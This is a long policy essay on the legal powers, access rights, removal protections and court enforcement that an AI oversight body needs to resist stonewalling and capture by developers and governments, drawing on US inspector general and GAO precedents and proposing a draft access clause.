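# What legal powers an AI oversight body needs to avoid capture and stonewalling

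## Capture, stonewalling and the oversight bodies compared

An oversight body is a public body that examines how another party behaves and reports on it. Some can also give orders, though many cannot. Governments have long used them to check their own spending and conduct. Since 2023 several governments have set up new ones to examine artificial intelligence, especially the most capable models, which a handful of companies (the developers) train. How well these new bodies work depends a good deal on law: which records they may see, who can dismiss their heads, who sets their budgets and whether anyone can stop them from publishing.

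An oversight body with able staff and a clear mandate can still fail if its staff never learn what they need to know or its leaders become unwilling to report it.

### How stonewalling leads to capture

Stonewalling means refusing, delaying or narrowing an overseer's access to information. In 2013 the top lawyer at the Peace Corps, the US volunteer agency, issued an opinion that limited what the agency's own inspector general could see of restricted sexual assault reports, even though the law in question required the inspector general to review how the agency handled those reports. Brian (2015), in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on "'All' Means 'All'*, told the Senate that getting access took two years of talks, two congressional hearings, bad press, a hold on the nomination of the agency's director and finally a signed memorandum. (POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a private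 watchdog group.)

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer's decisions shift steadily away from the public's interests and toward those of the party it oversees. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying American regulators of railways and airlines, some of which ended up shielding the firms they regulated from competition. A cruder case is the Minerals Management Service, a US agency that collected royalties from oil and gas companies and policed their offshore drilling. In 2008, the Interior Department's inspector general found that staff in the agency's royalty programme had accepted gifts and hospitality from the industry.

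Capture becomes more likely when an overseer has no right to information and depends on the goodwill of those it oversees. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models, often before release, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that no law lets it compel a company to hand one over. Its access came into doubt in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the two companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had examined them. Neither company confirmed the request at the time. The Trump administration later dropped it, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption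 at 17 days. Any company that complied with the request broke no British law, because none required it to give the institute access.

A harsh report on one model may lose the institute early access to the next, and that access is the main reason to listen to the institute. Its staff therefore have an incentive to soften their reports, even if no one threatens them. This does not prove that anyone has done so, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a report has been softened. Testers with a legal right to access the model would risk much less by being blunt.

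### Inspectors general, the GAO and the AI institutes

Most of the experience with these problems comes from two older American institutions that oversee government.

Congress created the inspectors general (IGs) with the Inspector General Act of 1978, after scandals in federal programmes that included fraud in health and welfare spending and bribery at the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing. An IG sits inside a federal agency with a staff of auditors and investigators, looks for waste, fraud and abuse, and reports to the agency's head and to Congress. IGs can recommend changes but not order them, so their influence depends on publicity and on what Congress does with their findings. The Act covers a little over 70 IGs, judging by a 2014 joint letter whose 47 signatories were, by Brian's count, nearly two-thirds of the total. She credits IGs with recovering $14.8 billion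 in the 2013 fiscal year. The Act entitles each IG to "all records" of the agency, but the Justice Department's lawyers read those words narrowly in a 2015 opinion.

Inspectors general (IGs) can also become lenient toward the agencies they oversee. Brian told the Senate that the IGs at the Defense and Veterans Affairs departments had withheld or delayed their own investigative reports, and she described acting IGs as auditioning for the permanent job.

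The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is part of the legislative branch, outside the agencies it reviews. Congress founded it in 1921 as the General Accounting Office to audit the executive branch's spending. Its head is the Comptroller General. The GAO now reviews almost any federal programme, usually because a congressional committee has asked or a statute requires it. In the mid-2020s it had more than 3,000 staff and a budget of a little over $800 million a year. Like IGs, it makes recommendations, and its disputes with agencies over access have reached the courts.

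AI safety institutes are far younger. Britain and the United States both announced theirs in November 2023, around the first international AI safety summit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries. In February 2025 the British government turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute, with a focus on national security and crime, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The US Commerce Secretary renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year. It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though its published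 assessments still carry the initials CAISI.

The AI Security Institute is much larger than CAISI. It lists more than 100 technical staff. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Budget slides from NIST (2026) put the figure at $11 million and propose $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year. Even $28 million is a tiny fraction of what a developer spends on a single generation of models.

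The bodies in both countries mainly do testing, and neither makes binding rules. CAISI's remit is broader and more unusual. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The center evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. Its job is also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

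### Overseeing a company from inside a government

When an inspector general asks another part of the government for a file, the file already belongs to the government, so a statute can settle the matter by granting access. A developer's training records and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are private property, and the company can claim trade secrecy and, in the United States, constitutional limits on searches. A legislature that wants an AI oversight body to see these materials therefore has to provide a procedure, such as a subpoena or an inspection, and a penalty for resisting it.

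Penalties are the only respect in which companies are easier to oversee than government agencies. A government can fine a company or keep its product off the market, whereas fining an agency only moves public money around. The Peace Corps finally gave way under political pressure, including a hold on its director's nomination, but senators have no power to hold up the appointment of a developer's chief executive.

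An AI oversight body is also likely to have less expertise than the companies it examines. Federal auditors know federal accounting at least as well as the agencies do. In AI, most of the researchers able to evaluate an advanced model work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026). An AI body has to recruit from the industry it examines and will lose people back to it. The British institute advertises that its chief technology officer led a team at OpenAI. Such experience is mostly a strength, since testers who have never trained a large model would be easy to fool, but it means that the body and the companies draw on the same small group of people. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee objected that the chair of ARIA, a public research funder,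 meant to stay on while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. The committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), called this a clear conflict of interest. ARIA does not oversee Anthropic, and a conflict of interest is not yet capture, but the same few people could as easily end up on both sides of an evaluation.

The largest structural difference is in how each body relates to the government. An IG oversees its own parent department and has an ally outside it in Congress. An AI institute has to deal with both the developer it oversees and a parent department that has its own plans for AI.

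Britain's October 2026 spending package gives the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same announcement puts £60 million more into a fund that invests in British AI companies, and it welcomes up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new government-backed biosecurity laboratory. The government therefore pays for testing these two companies' models while accepting a large gift in kind from them. This money need not influence any test result, but it gives ministers a reason to dislike a damaging one.

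In the United States, the testing body itself, CAISI, is also meant to promote AI. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) puts supporting the "diffusion and adoption" of AI at the top of CAISI's focus areas. Congress may write both roles into law. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to give the center a statutory basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have the center measure AI's risks and also support American leadership in the technology. The center would have no enforcement authority and would need a company's consent to publish anything that company had shared.

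The department and the developer do not always want the same thing from an oversight body. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about press reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, and asked that publication continue. The reports tied the order to national security, not to any company's complaint. ABC News reported that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. The halt may not have been immediate or complete, since NIST lists an assessment of a model that came out on 16 June, a week after the first press report. That model is Chinese, however, so a finding against it would not embarrass an American developer or the Commerce Department.

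By November the center's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials whom the Associated Press did not name. Critics feared that the White House would mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center prominence and money. They could both be right. In either case, the center was in no position to resist, because its director had resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the head of NIST would fill in.

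The British case also involved pressure from a foreign government. The September request came from Washington, over which neither Parliament nor the institute's parent department has authority. A British access law would at least have forced the two companies to choose between obeying it and granting Washington's request.

### Ways to defeat an overseer

The table lists the main ways to defeat an overseer. For each, it shows who could use it against an AI institute and which legal power is meant to prevent it.

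| Tactic | Who can use it against an AI institute | Example | Power meant to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse access | Developer | The US Chemical Safety Board kept senior officials' emails from its IG, in Brian's account | Access right: a legal entitlement to see records, systems or people |
| Delay | Developer | The Peace Corps held out for two years | Statutory deadlines, with a report to the legislature when one passes |
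| Ignore a demand | Developer | A company leaves a voluntary request unanswered | Administrative subpoena (a written demand that a court will enforce) and penalties |
| Replace the head | Parent department or head of government | In April 2026 a new CAISI director lost the job within days | Fixed term and for-cause removal protection (dismissal only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty) |
| Abolish the body | Government, or the legislature if the body has its own statute | H.R. 9363 would close the center five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it | A founding statute with no expiry date |
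| Order work stopped | Parent department | The Attorney General may forbid certain sensitive audits by the Justice Department's IG | A ban on direction (outside orders about what to examine, drop or publish), or a duty to disclose each order |
| Suppress findings | Parent department; developer, where publication needs its consent | The reported halt to CAISI's publications | A right or duty to publish |
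| Cut funds | Parent department or legislature | CAISI's money is a line in NIST's budget plan | A protected budget, such as a separate appropriation or a levy on developers |
| Choose the evaluator | Developer | A company picks and pays the firm that tests its model | Independent evaluators whom a public body licenses or assigns |
| Silence employees | Developer | A contract forbids staff to speak to officials | Protection for employees who report |

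Each power protects against only one kind of interference. The Justice Department's inspector general may have a clear right to a file and still never read it, because the Attorney General can forbid the audit that requires it, as long as Congress gets a written explanation. An AI institute with the right to test every model would gain little from it if a minister could suppress the results.

The second column shows the main difference from the American precedents. An agency can attempt most of these tactics against its IG itself, so a statute that constrains the agency deals with most of the threat. With an AI institute, the developer holds the information, while the government controls the institute's leadership, money and permission to publish. To deal with both threats, a statute would have to give the institute access to developers' models and also protect it from ministers.

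## A right to see all records

The words "all records" come from section 6(a)(1) of the Inspector General Act, and they cover whatever an agency holds about its own programmes. The Justice Department got an inspector general (IG) in 1988, and for about 22 years nobody there disputed what those words meant. Then the FBI, which is part of the department, decided that they did not cover some of its most sensitive files. Congress had to pass three laws before the IG's right to see those files was secure again.

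### How the FBI came to refuse

In November 2009 the IG's office began to review the department's use of the material witness statute, which lets the government detain a person whose testimony it needs in a criminal case. The office wanted to know whether officials had violated the rights of people they detained after the September 11 attacks. The government had held most of them to testify before grand juries, which decide in secret whether to bring charges, so the files were full of grand jury material.

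The office's own summary of what followed is attached to a letter to the department's lawyers from a Republican senator and a Democratic congressman (Grassley and Conyers, 2014). During 2010, three US Attorneys' offices and the department's National Security Division gave the office their grand jury material. That August, the office asked the FBI for its files on the first of 13 witnesses. In October, the FBI's lawyers replied that grand jury secrecy forbade them to share grand jury material. They also claimed a right to withhold wiretaps, credit reports, medical information, anything under a non-disclosure agreement and several other categories, and insisted on checking every page before release.

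The law had not changed, and since 2001 the FBI had routinely given the office material of this kind, even for its review of Robert Hanssen, the agent who spied for Moscow. Michael Horowitz, who became the IG in 2012, pointed out that the refusals began shortly after his office had published a series of critical reports, but he would not speculate about motives.

He described the delays at a September 2014 hearing, transcribed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Access to Justice?* (2014). The grand jury records for the material witness review took almost a year to arrive. The FBI held up other records for months with an objection about personal data, which it later withdrew. During an audit of the FBI's cyber work, a witness was ready to hand over an organisation chart on the spot but had to send it through the general counsel's office, which took weeks. The Drug Enforcement Administration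 (DEA) produced a chart with the names whited out, so the auditors could not tell whom to interview.

*Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight* (Horowitz, 2015) lists other reviews that were delayed. They covered Operation Fast and Furious (in which federal agents let smugglers take guns to Mexico), the FBI's use of national security letters (demands for customer records that need no judge's approval), the sharing of intelligence before the Boston Marathon bombing, the DEA's handling of confidential sources, and two cases of alleged retaliation against FBI whistleblowers. Horowitz did not say how long each delay lasted, only that delays sometimes lasted "months on end".

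Horowitz got the records in every one of these cases, because the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General ordered the FBI to release the records after finding that his review would help them manage the department. In *Access to Justice?*, his written statement for the House hearing, Horowitz (2014) thanked them but objected to needing their order, since Congress had already granted him access. The officials who gave permission also ran the department he was examining, each appeal took time, and a later Attorney General might refuse.

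He also noticed that the department's Office of Professional Responsibility, an internal ethics office with no statutory independence, was still getting grand jury and wiretap material without objection. He presumed that his own office was treated differently because it was independent. If he was right, an AI oversight body should expect its parent department to share less with it once it becomes independent, and its statute should give it a stronger right of access to compensate.

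Grassley and Conyers saw that the department had reversed the requirement in section 8E of the Act, which obliged the Attorney General to give written reasons when he forbade a sensitive audit. Under the new practice, he had to write only when he granted access. If he did nothing, the IG went without the records and Congress heard nothing. Horowitz testified that Attorney General Eric Holder had never used section 8E during his tenure.

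### Why "all" did not mean all

In May 2014 the Deputy Attorney General asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, to settle the matter. The office answered 14 months later, on 20 July 2015.

The lawyers faced conflicting statutes. The IG Act required officials to hand over "all records", but three other laws barred them from disclosing grand jury proceedings, wiretap contents, and consumer credit data that the FBI had obtained with national security letters. An official who obeyed the IG could in theory face contempt of court, a civil suit or prosecution.

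In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015), the lawyers first looked for ways to avoid the conflict. Each secrecy law had exceptions, and they read these generously:

- Officials could disclose wiretap contents to the IG when this would help either side with law enforcement duties, including the leadership's supervision of law enforcement policy.
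- They could disclose grand jury material when a government attorney decided that it could assist her own criminal law enforcement work.
- The FBI could disclose credit data when this could assist in approving, conducting or supervising foreign counterintelligence investigations.

Most of the IG's requests would have fitted one of these exceptions. The secrecy laws still barred disclosure for reviews with little or no connection to the work those exceptions covered, such as an audit of ordinary administration. But the department's own employees would now decide, request by request, whether an exception applied.

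For the requests that fitted no exception, the lawyers relied on two rules of interpretation: courts do not assume Congress meant to override privacy protections for highly sensitive information unless it clearly says so, and a specific statute prevails over a general one. The secrecy laws specified what information they covered, who could receive it and when, whereas section 6(a)(1) was general. The Supreme Court had held that sweeping words such as "all" are not a clear statement by themselves, though the lawyers said a phrase such as "notwithstanding any other law" might have been one. They also found a Senate committee report from 1978 that described the IGs' access as "subject, of course, to the provisions of other statutes".

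The inspectors general had good answers to most of this. A neighbouring clause of the Act made requests for information or assistance subject to "any existing statutory restriction". Section 6(a)(1) had no such words, which suggests that Congress omitted them on purpose. Congress had also provided a procedure for sensitive cases, in section 8E, which it would hardly have needed if secrecy laws already blocked access. Two federal judges had ruled in the late 1990s, at the department's own urging, that the IG's lawyers counted as government attorneys who could see grand jury material. The Office of Legal Counsel called the argument based on the neighbouring clause plausible but not clear enough.

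The FBI had also made a weaker argument. The Act requires an IG to report to the agency's head when someone has "unreasonably refused" information, and the FBI inferred that some refusals must be reasonable. But the wording only lets an IG decide which refusals are worth escalating, as the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (2015) later pointed out in a letter to Congress.

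The inspectors general had the stronger argument based on the law's purpose and past practice, though a sentence in the 1978 committee report helped the other side. Anyone drafting an access law should assume that opposing lawyers will find any similar sentence in the committee reports.

### The rider that failed and the one that worked

Congress had tried to end the dispute before the opinion came out. In December 2014 it attached a spending condition, or rider, to the department's annual funding. The rider, Section 218, barred the department from using the money to deny the IG timely access, except under "an express limitation of section 6(a)" of the IG Act. The DEA soon handed over records it had been contesting, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Watchdog Barks for Access to FBI Records*. The FBI did not change its position, and the IG reported four failures to Congress.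 The department then asked Congress to drop the rider from the next year's budget.

The Office of Legal Counsel found three possible meanings in the phrase "express limitation of section 6(a)". It could mean limits that appear in section 6(a) or mention it, limits aimed specifically at the IG, or any explicit secrecy law that in effect limits section 6(a). The office chose the third, reasoning that courts are very reluctant to treat a spending law as changing other laws unless its wording is unmistakable. The FBI could therefore keep withholding the material that had led Congress to pass the rider.

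The effects showed within weeks. In August 2015, Horowitz told a Senate hearing that his office had just received redacted records for its review of the FBI's bulk collection of telephone data (*Justice Department Watchdog Fears Redaction Creep Will Obstruct Oversight*, The Intercept, 2015). He also warned that agencies might now justify a refusal with any of the more than 1,000 federal laws that restrict disclosure in some way. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had already refused its IG some records because another statute might forbid their release. According to the council, he could not complete his audit as a result.

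Congress tried again in December 2015. Section 540 of the next funding law barred agencies from denying the IG access under any law unless that law expressly refers to the IG and expressly limits the IG's access. This time the lawyers agreed that the wording was clear. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) told the department that it "may (and must)" disregard the three secrecy laws when the IG asked for records. But Section 540 would expire with the fiscal year, at the end of September 2016.

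That December, Congress permanently fixed the problem by passing the *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*. The Act protects every IG with wording that the department's lawyers had already accepted.

| Wording or rule in the 2016 Act | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|
| "timely access" | The 1978 text had no reference to time, so an agency could deliver a record a year late and claim to have complied |
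| "notwithstanding any other provision of law" | Specific secrecy laws overrode the general word "all" |
| An exception only for a law that expressly refers to the IG and limits the IG's access | Lawyers could treat any secrecy law as an implied exception |
| That law must be one "enacted by Congress" | Agencies cited non-disclosure agreements, memoranda and common-law privileges |
| For grand jury material, other IGs apply to the Attorney General, who has 15 days to answer and may refuse only on five listed grounds; the Justice Department's IG needs no such permission | A request could sit unanswered, with no report to Congress |
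| No new right for an IG to publish protected information | Opponents could treat access by the IG as if it were release to the public |
| IGs must describe each refusal or significant delay in their regular reports, with the agency's justification | An agency could obstruct an IG without Congress knowing |

The Act still doesn't say how many days "timely" means. The right still covers only records that "relate to" the agency's programmes, and the access clause doesn't say who decides whether they do. The Act also widened section 8E, so the Attorney General can now block access to particular sensitive information without stopping the whole audit. That may do less damage to an audit, but the power is also easier to use. The requirement to explain each use to Congress may be what keeps its use rare. In *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General*, a hostile critique of the 2015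 opinion, von Spakovsky and Seibler (2015) knew of only one occasion on which an Attorney General had invoked section 8E, to delay the release of a report that might have exposed a DEA informant.

### Who decides what is relevant, and who settles disputes

An organization under oversight should not decide which of its records are relevant. Horowitz told the House committee that his staff sometimes received a set of documents from the FBI and then learned from witnesses that there were more. The only check on the FBI's selection was the chance that someone would mention what was missing. Letting an organization screen its records also warns the people under review. The inspectors general council feared that records might disappear and that informants might be in danger. Even an honest delay does harm, because officials retire or change jobs before investigators reach them.

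Sheila Jackson Lee, a member of the committee, compared the FBI's screening to a lawsuit, where each side's lawyers review their client's files before handing them over. Horowitz agreed that his staff felt like litigants. But in a lawsuit, a judge can order a party to produce what it held back and penalise it for hiding things, and the IG had no judge to turn to. An AI developer will make the same comparison, and will have a stronger case than the FBI did because it is a private party with rights of its own. It should be able to object that a request is too broad or too costly, as long as someone outside the company rules on the objection.

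The dispute also shows why the overseen party's own lawyers should not make the final decision on access. The FBI's lawyers made the original decision, and another office in the same department reviewed it. The reviewers were not necessarily biased, and they sided with the IG in their 2016 opinion, once Congress had been clear. But the delay did as much damage as any ruling, because the FBI could go on refusing until someone above it stepped in. The IG's office had first asked for these files in 2010, and an earlier request for an opinion, made in 2011, had been withdrawn.

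Such disputes continue. In September 2026 the GAO, whose access rights come from a different statute, reported that agencies had withheld records it needed to check how the cost-cutting team known as DOGE had handled government data. Two of the agencies disputed the GAO's authority to investigate at all (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*).

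An AI oversight body could face this problem twice, because a developer's lawyers might reject a request and the parent department's lawyers might then advise that the body has no power to insist. The body therefore needs its own lawyers and the right to go to court in its own name.

### A clause for AI developers

A clause adapted from the 2016 Act could read as follows.

1. The oversight body may examine any record, system or model that a developer holds or can obtain and that the body considers relevant to its functions. The developer shall give access within ten working days.
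2. This right applies notwithstanding any other law, except an Act of the legislature that names the body and limits its access.
3. A developer may not refuse access because a record contains a trade secret. It may mark the record as secret, and any member of the body's staff who then discloses it without authority commits an offence. The body shall examine model weights on the developer's own systems unless a court finds that this would defeat the examination.
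4. A developer may not refuse access because a record contains personal data. It shall replace the names of its users with codes unless the body asks for the names in writing. It may not remove the names of its own staff.
5. No contract is a ground for refusal or delay, and nobody is liable for breaking a contract by complying with this clause.
6. Only the responsible minister may withhold classified information. The minister shall give the body written reasons within seven days, and the body shall inform the legislature within thirty days after that.
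7. A court shall decide any objection. Until it does, the developer shall preserve the records and, apart from model weights, lodge a sealed copy with the court.
8. Nothing in this clause permits the body to publish information that another law protects.

The ten-day deadline is a guess at what a large company can manage. A legislature might allow longer for bulky technical records, but the clause needs a fixed limit. In the United States, the clause would also need a supporting subpoena or inspection procedure.

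The fourth paragraph's treatment of names comes from the DEA's organisation chart. Testers can usually study how people use a model without knowing who those people are, but they cannot investigate a decision to release a model if the company has removed the names of everyone involved.

The access right should override non-disclosure agreements. Otherwise, a developer could exempt any file by promising somebody to keep it secret. The FBI cited such agreements among its reasons for refusing access, and developers have them with cloud providers, data suppliers, customers and outside testers.

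The paragraph on classified work follows the 2016 Act's rule for the Energy Department, which looks after American nuclear weapons. The Energy Secretary may keep certain nuclear and intelligence information from the department's IG, but must give written reasons within seven days, and the IG then has thirty days to send Congress a statement. A developer working for a defence ministry could not invoke this exception itself. The minister could still abuse it to protect a favoured supplier, but the legislature would hear of it.

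The clause does not override the confidentiality of legal advice, which the FBI also cited. Private companies have a right to that confidentiality, and the courts would probably protect it whatever the statute said. But copying a lawyer into an email does not turn test results into legal advice, and the body should be able to demand a list of any records the company withholds on this ground.

The most serious objection to this right is that the material might leak. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and no court order can undo the theft. A body that kept copies from every leading developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Its staff might also leave to work for one developer and take with them what they had learned from a rival's records.

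The inspectors general answered a milder version of this objection by pointing to their record. Horowitz testified that over 26 years his office had handled some of the government's most sensitive information properly "without exception", including the files on the Hanssen case and on surveillance after September 11. He was describing his own office, but the FBI's willingness to share such files until 2010 gives his account some support. Congress accepted the general point, and section 540 required the IG to observe the legal limits on disclosing whatever an agency handed over.

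That answer works well for documents. Criminal penalties, security clearances, logs of who opened which file and a waiting period before staff can join a competitor would reduce the danger without requiring the developer to withhold anything. It works less well for model weights, where a single failure could be irreversible, so the clause requires the body to examine them on the developer's own systems.

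If the weights stay on the developer's machines, the developer could show testers a different model from the one it sells. The body can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the tested model, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters them, and comparing it with the fingerprint of the version in public use. It would need access to the company's live systems for this, which is why the first paragraph covers systems as well as records.

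## Enforcing access when an agency refuses

An inspector general cannot take an agency to court, but since 1980 a statute has allowed the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, to sue an agency that withholds records. The GAO has apparently used this power only once, in 2002, when it sued Vice President Dick Cheney and lost. Agencies that refuse it records today have little reason to expect another lawsuit.

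### From request to lawsuit

Under section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, every agency must give the Comptroller General the information he or she requires about its duties, activities and finances. When an agency refuses, the procedure is as follows.

1. GAO staff ask for the record and wait a "reasonable time", which the statute does not define.
2. The Comptroller General writes to the agency's head, stating the reason for the request and the legal authority for it. The head has 20 days to reply, and the reply must describe what the agency is withholding and explain why.
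3. If the GAO still has not seen the record after those 20 days, the Comptroller General may report the refusal to the President, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, the White House's budget office), the Attorney General, the agency's head and Congress.
4. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court can order the agency's head to produce the record, and can punish disobedience as contempt.

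The President or the budget director can block the suit during the second 20 days by certifying that the record falls under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal deliberations or its exemption for law enforcement files, and that disclosure could be expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government". The President or the director must make this decision personally and explain it completely, but the statute provides no appeal. The GAO also cannot sue for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence, or for records that another statute specifically exempts.

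The section does not stop the budget director from certifying the budget office's own records. An AI statute with a similar block should let a judge review each certificate, particularly when the official who signs it runs the office that is refusing access.

The GAO cannot subpoena a federal agency. It can subpoena people and companies outside the federal government, but only for records it has a right to see by law or by agreement. A developer that sold a model to an agency might have to produce its records of that contract, but the GAO could not use the same power to demand the developer's training records in general.

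### The energy task force case

In January 2001 President George W. Bush set up a task force under Cheney to recommend a national energy policy. Two House Democrats, John Dingell and Henry Waxman, had heard that political contributors were among the outsiders at its meetings, and in April they asked the GAO to investigate. Both were ranking members, the most senior members of the minority party on their committees.

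The GAO wanted to know who had attended the meetings, whom Cheney and his staff had consulted, how they had chosen those people and what the work had cost. David Walker, the Comptroller General, dropped an early request for minutes and notes. Cheney's office supplied some expense records without explaining what the money was for, and later provided the names of six staff members. Its lawyers argued that the GAO had no authority to conduct the review.

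Walker sent his demand letter in July 2001 and his report to Congress and the President in August. Either Bush or the budget director could have signed a certificate that might have stopped the case, but neither did. Walker set the dispute aside for some months after the September 11 attacks. In January 2002, four Democratic senators who chaired committees or subcommittees urged him to continue, and he sued the following month.

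Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the suit, *Walker v. Cheney*, that December, 19 months after the GAO's first request. He held that Walker lacked standing, which requires anyone who sues in federal court to have suffered a concrete injury of their own. He therefore did not decide whether the GAO had a right to the records.

Bates reasoned that Walker had lost nothing personally, because the claim would pass to his successor if he retired the next day. The injury to Walker's office did not count either, since he sought the records as an agent of Congress. Bates found the remaining injury, to Congress itself, too vague. Congress had a general interest in making laws and overseeing the government, but no committee had requested or subpoenaed these documents, and neither chamber had authorised the suit. Bates relied mainly on *Raines v. Byrd*,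 a 1997 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let six members of Congress challenge a law that reduced the power of Congress as a whole.

The 1980 statute authorised suits of this kind, but Bates said that a general grant of power 22 years earlier did not show that the current Congress wanted a court to settle this constitutional dispute. He added that no court had ever ordered the executive branch to give a document to Congress or its agents.

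GAO (2003) called the decision wrong in a press statement, arguing that the legislators in *Raines* had wanted to strike down a statute, whereas the GAO was trying to carry one out. The agency also insisted that the four senators had written on behalf of their committees, though Bates had pointed out that they did not use committee letterhead or sign as chairs. It complained that private citizens now had more power than the Comptroller General to get information from the executive branch. Bates had distinguished Walker's claim from those of private plaintiffs, who have a personal stake in the information they seek.

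The GAO still chose not to appeal. It expected further litigation to be expensive and take several years, and private groups were already suing for much of the same information. Republicans had also won back the Senate a month before the ruling, so the senators who had encouraged the suit were losing their chairmanships. The GAO maintained that the decision applied only to the unusual facts of the case, and said it remained ready to sue in future.

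A commentary on the legal website FindLaw rejected that reading because Bates's reasoning depended on who was suing, not on the defendant being the Vice President. The commentary was mostly right. Bates left open whether the GAO could sue with explicit backing from Congress, but without that backing his argument would defeat a GAO suit against any agency.

The decision weakened the GAO's position in other disputes. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Government Accountability Office Improvement Act of 2010* (2010), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were by then routinely refusing to show the GAO companies' merger filings. The Food and Drug Administration insisted on redacting trade secrets first, which caused long delays. The GAO does not seem to have sued any of them, but the decision cannot fully explain why, since the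 GAO had not sued anyone in the 22 years before it either.

### What Congress repaired in 2017

One of these stalemates eventually led Congress to act. The Department of Health and Human Services keeps a database of newly hired workers, their employers and their pay to help collect child support. The GAO wanted to use it to check whether people receiving means-tested benefits earned too much to qualify. The department refused because the law that created the database did not list the GAO among its permitted users. The Justice Department's lawyers had interpreted the words "all records" similarly in their 2015 opinion on inspectors general.

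A bill to settle the matter passed the House 403 to 0 in 2016, but an anonymous senator then held it up. The Senate passed it 99 to 0 in January 2017 (Congressional Record, 2017). The *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017* gave the GAO access to the database and restated the Comptroller General's authority to obtain agency records, including by suing. It also requires courts to recognise "the continuing force and effect" of that authority until Congress repeals it, which answers Bates's objection that an earlier Congress had granted the power.

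His other objection may still hold, because Congress cannot give standing to someone who lacks it under the Constitution. Bates had noted that the plaintiffs in *Raines* lost even though a statute expressly allowed them to sue. In 2010, the Senate committee answered that an agency injures both the GAO and Congress when it withholds information that the law requires it to hand over.

An appeals court accepted a similar argument from members of Congress. In 2017, members of the House oversight committee sued the General Services Administration under an old law that lets seven of them demand records from an agency. The court ruled 2-1 in 2020 that they had standing. According to the Levin Center's *Rule of Seven Case*, the Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling in 2023, but the members dropped the case weeks later because they had received almost everything they wanted. The Supreme Court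 vacated the appeals court's decision, so it does not bind later judges. The GAO might well win a suit today, but neither side can be sure.

The 2017 Act did not change the two 20-day periods or the power to block a suit by certificate, and it gave the GAO no subpoena power over agencies. Congress also left out several parts of the 2010 bill. One would have guaranteed the GAO's right to copy records, because some agencies made auditors read files on site and take nothing away.

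### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

Resistance to the GAO grew after President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. By late April, the GAO had 39 open inquiries into the administration's freezing of money that Congress had approved. Comptroller General Gene Dodaro told senators that the budget office "has not been responsive" to questions about the freezes (Tully-McManus, 2025, *GAO: Administration ignores watchdog in 39 funding probes*). The Environmental Protection Agency was also uncooperative.

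The best-documented refusals concern DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. GAO's *DOGE: Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026) examined whether DOGE staff with posts in the Executive Office of the President had taken ethics training and disclosed their finances. The auditors asked the White House and 25 agencies for records:

| Who was asked | Response by late July 2026 |
|---|---|
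| Nine agencies | Supplied information on 64 people |
| Six agencies | Replied that they had no such staff |
| Ten agencies | Did not provide the information |
| The White House | Answered some questions, but supplied no training records or financial disclosures and did not respond to requests for interviews |

The GAO used court filings and other sources to identify 206 people. The nine agencies' records showed that 49 of the 64 had completed ethics training, though some of the others may have taken it elsewhere. White House officials told the auditors that DOGE staff got the same training as their colleagues, but the GAO could not confirm this without the records.

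The GAO also wrote to Elon Musk at Tesla's headquarters to ask about his role. Someone signed for the letter, but nobody answered it, according to *Congress' Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*, from the Washington news outlet NOTUS. The audit began in March 2025, and the report came out in August 2026. By then at least 128 of the 206 people had left their White House posts, and DOGE's temporary organisation had shut down.

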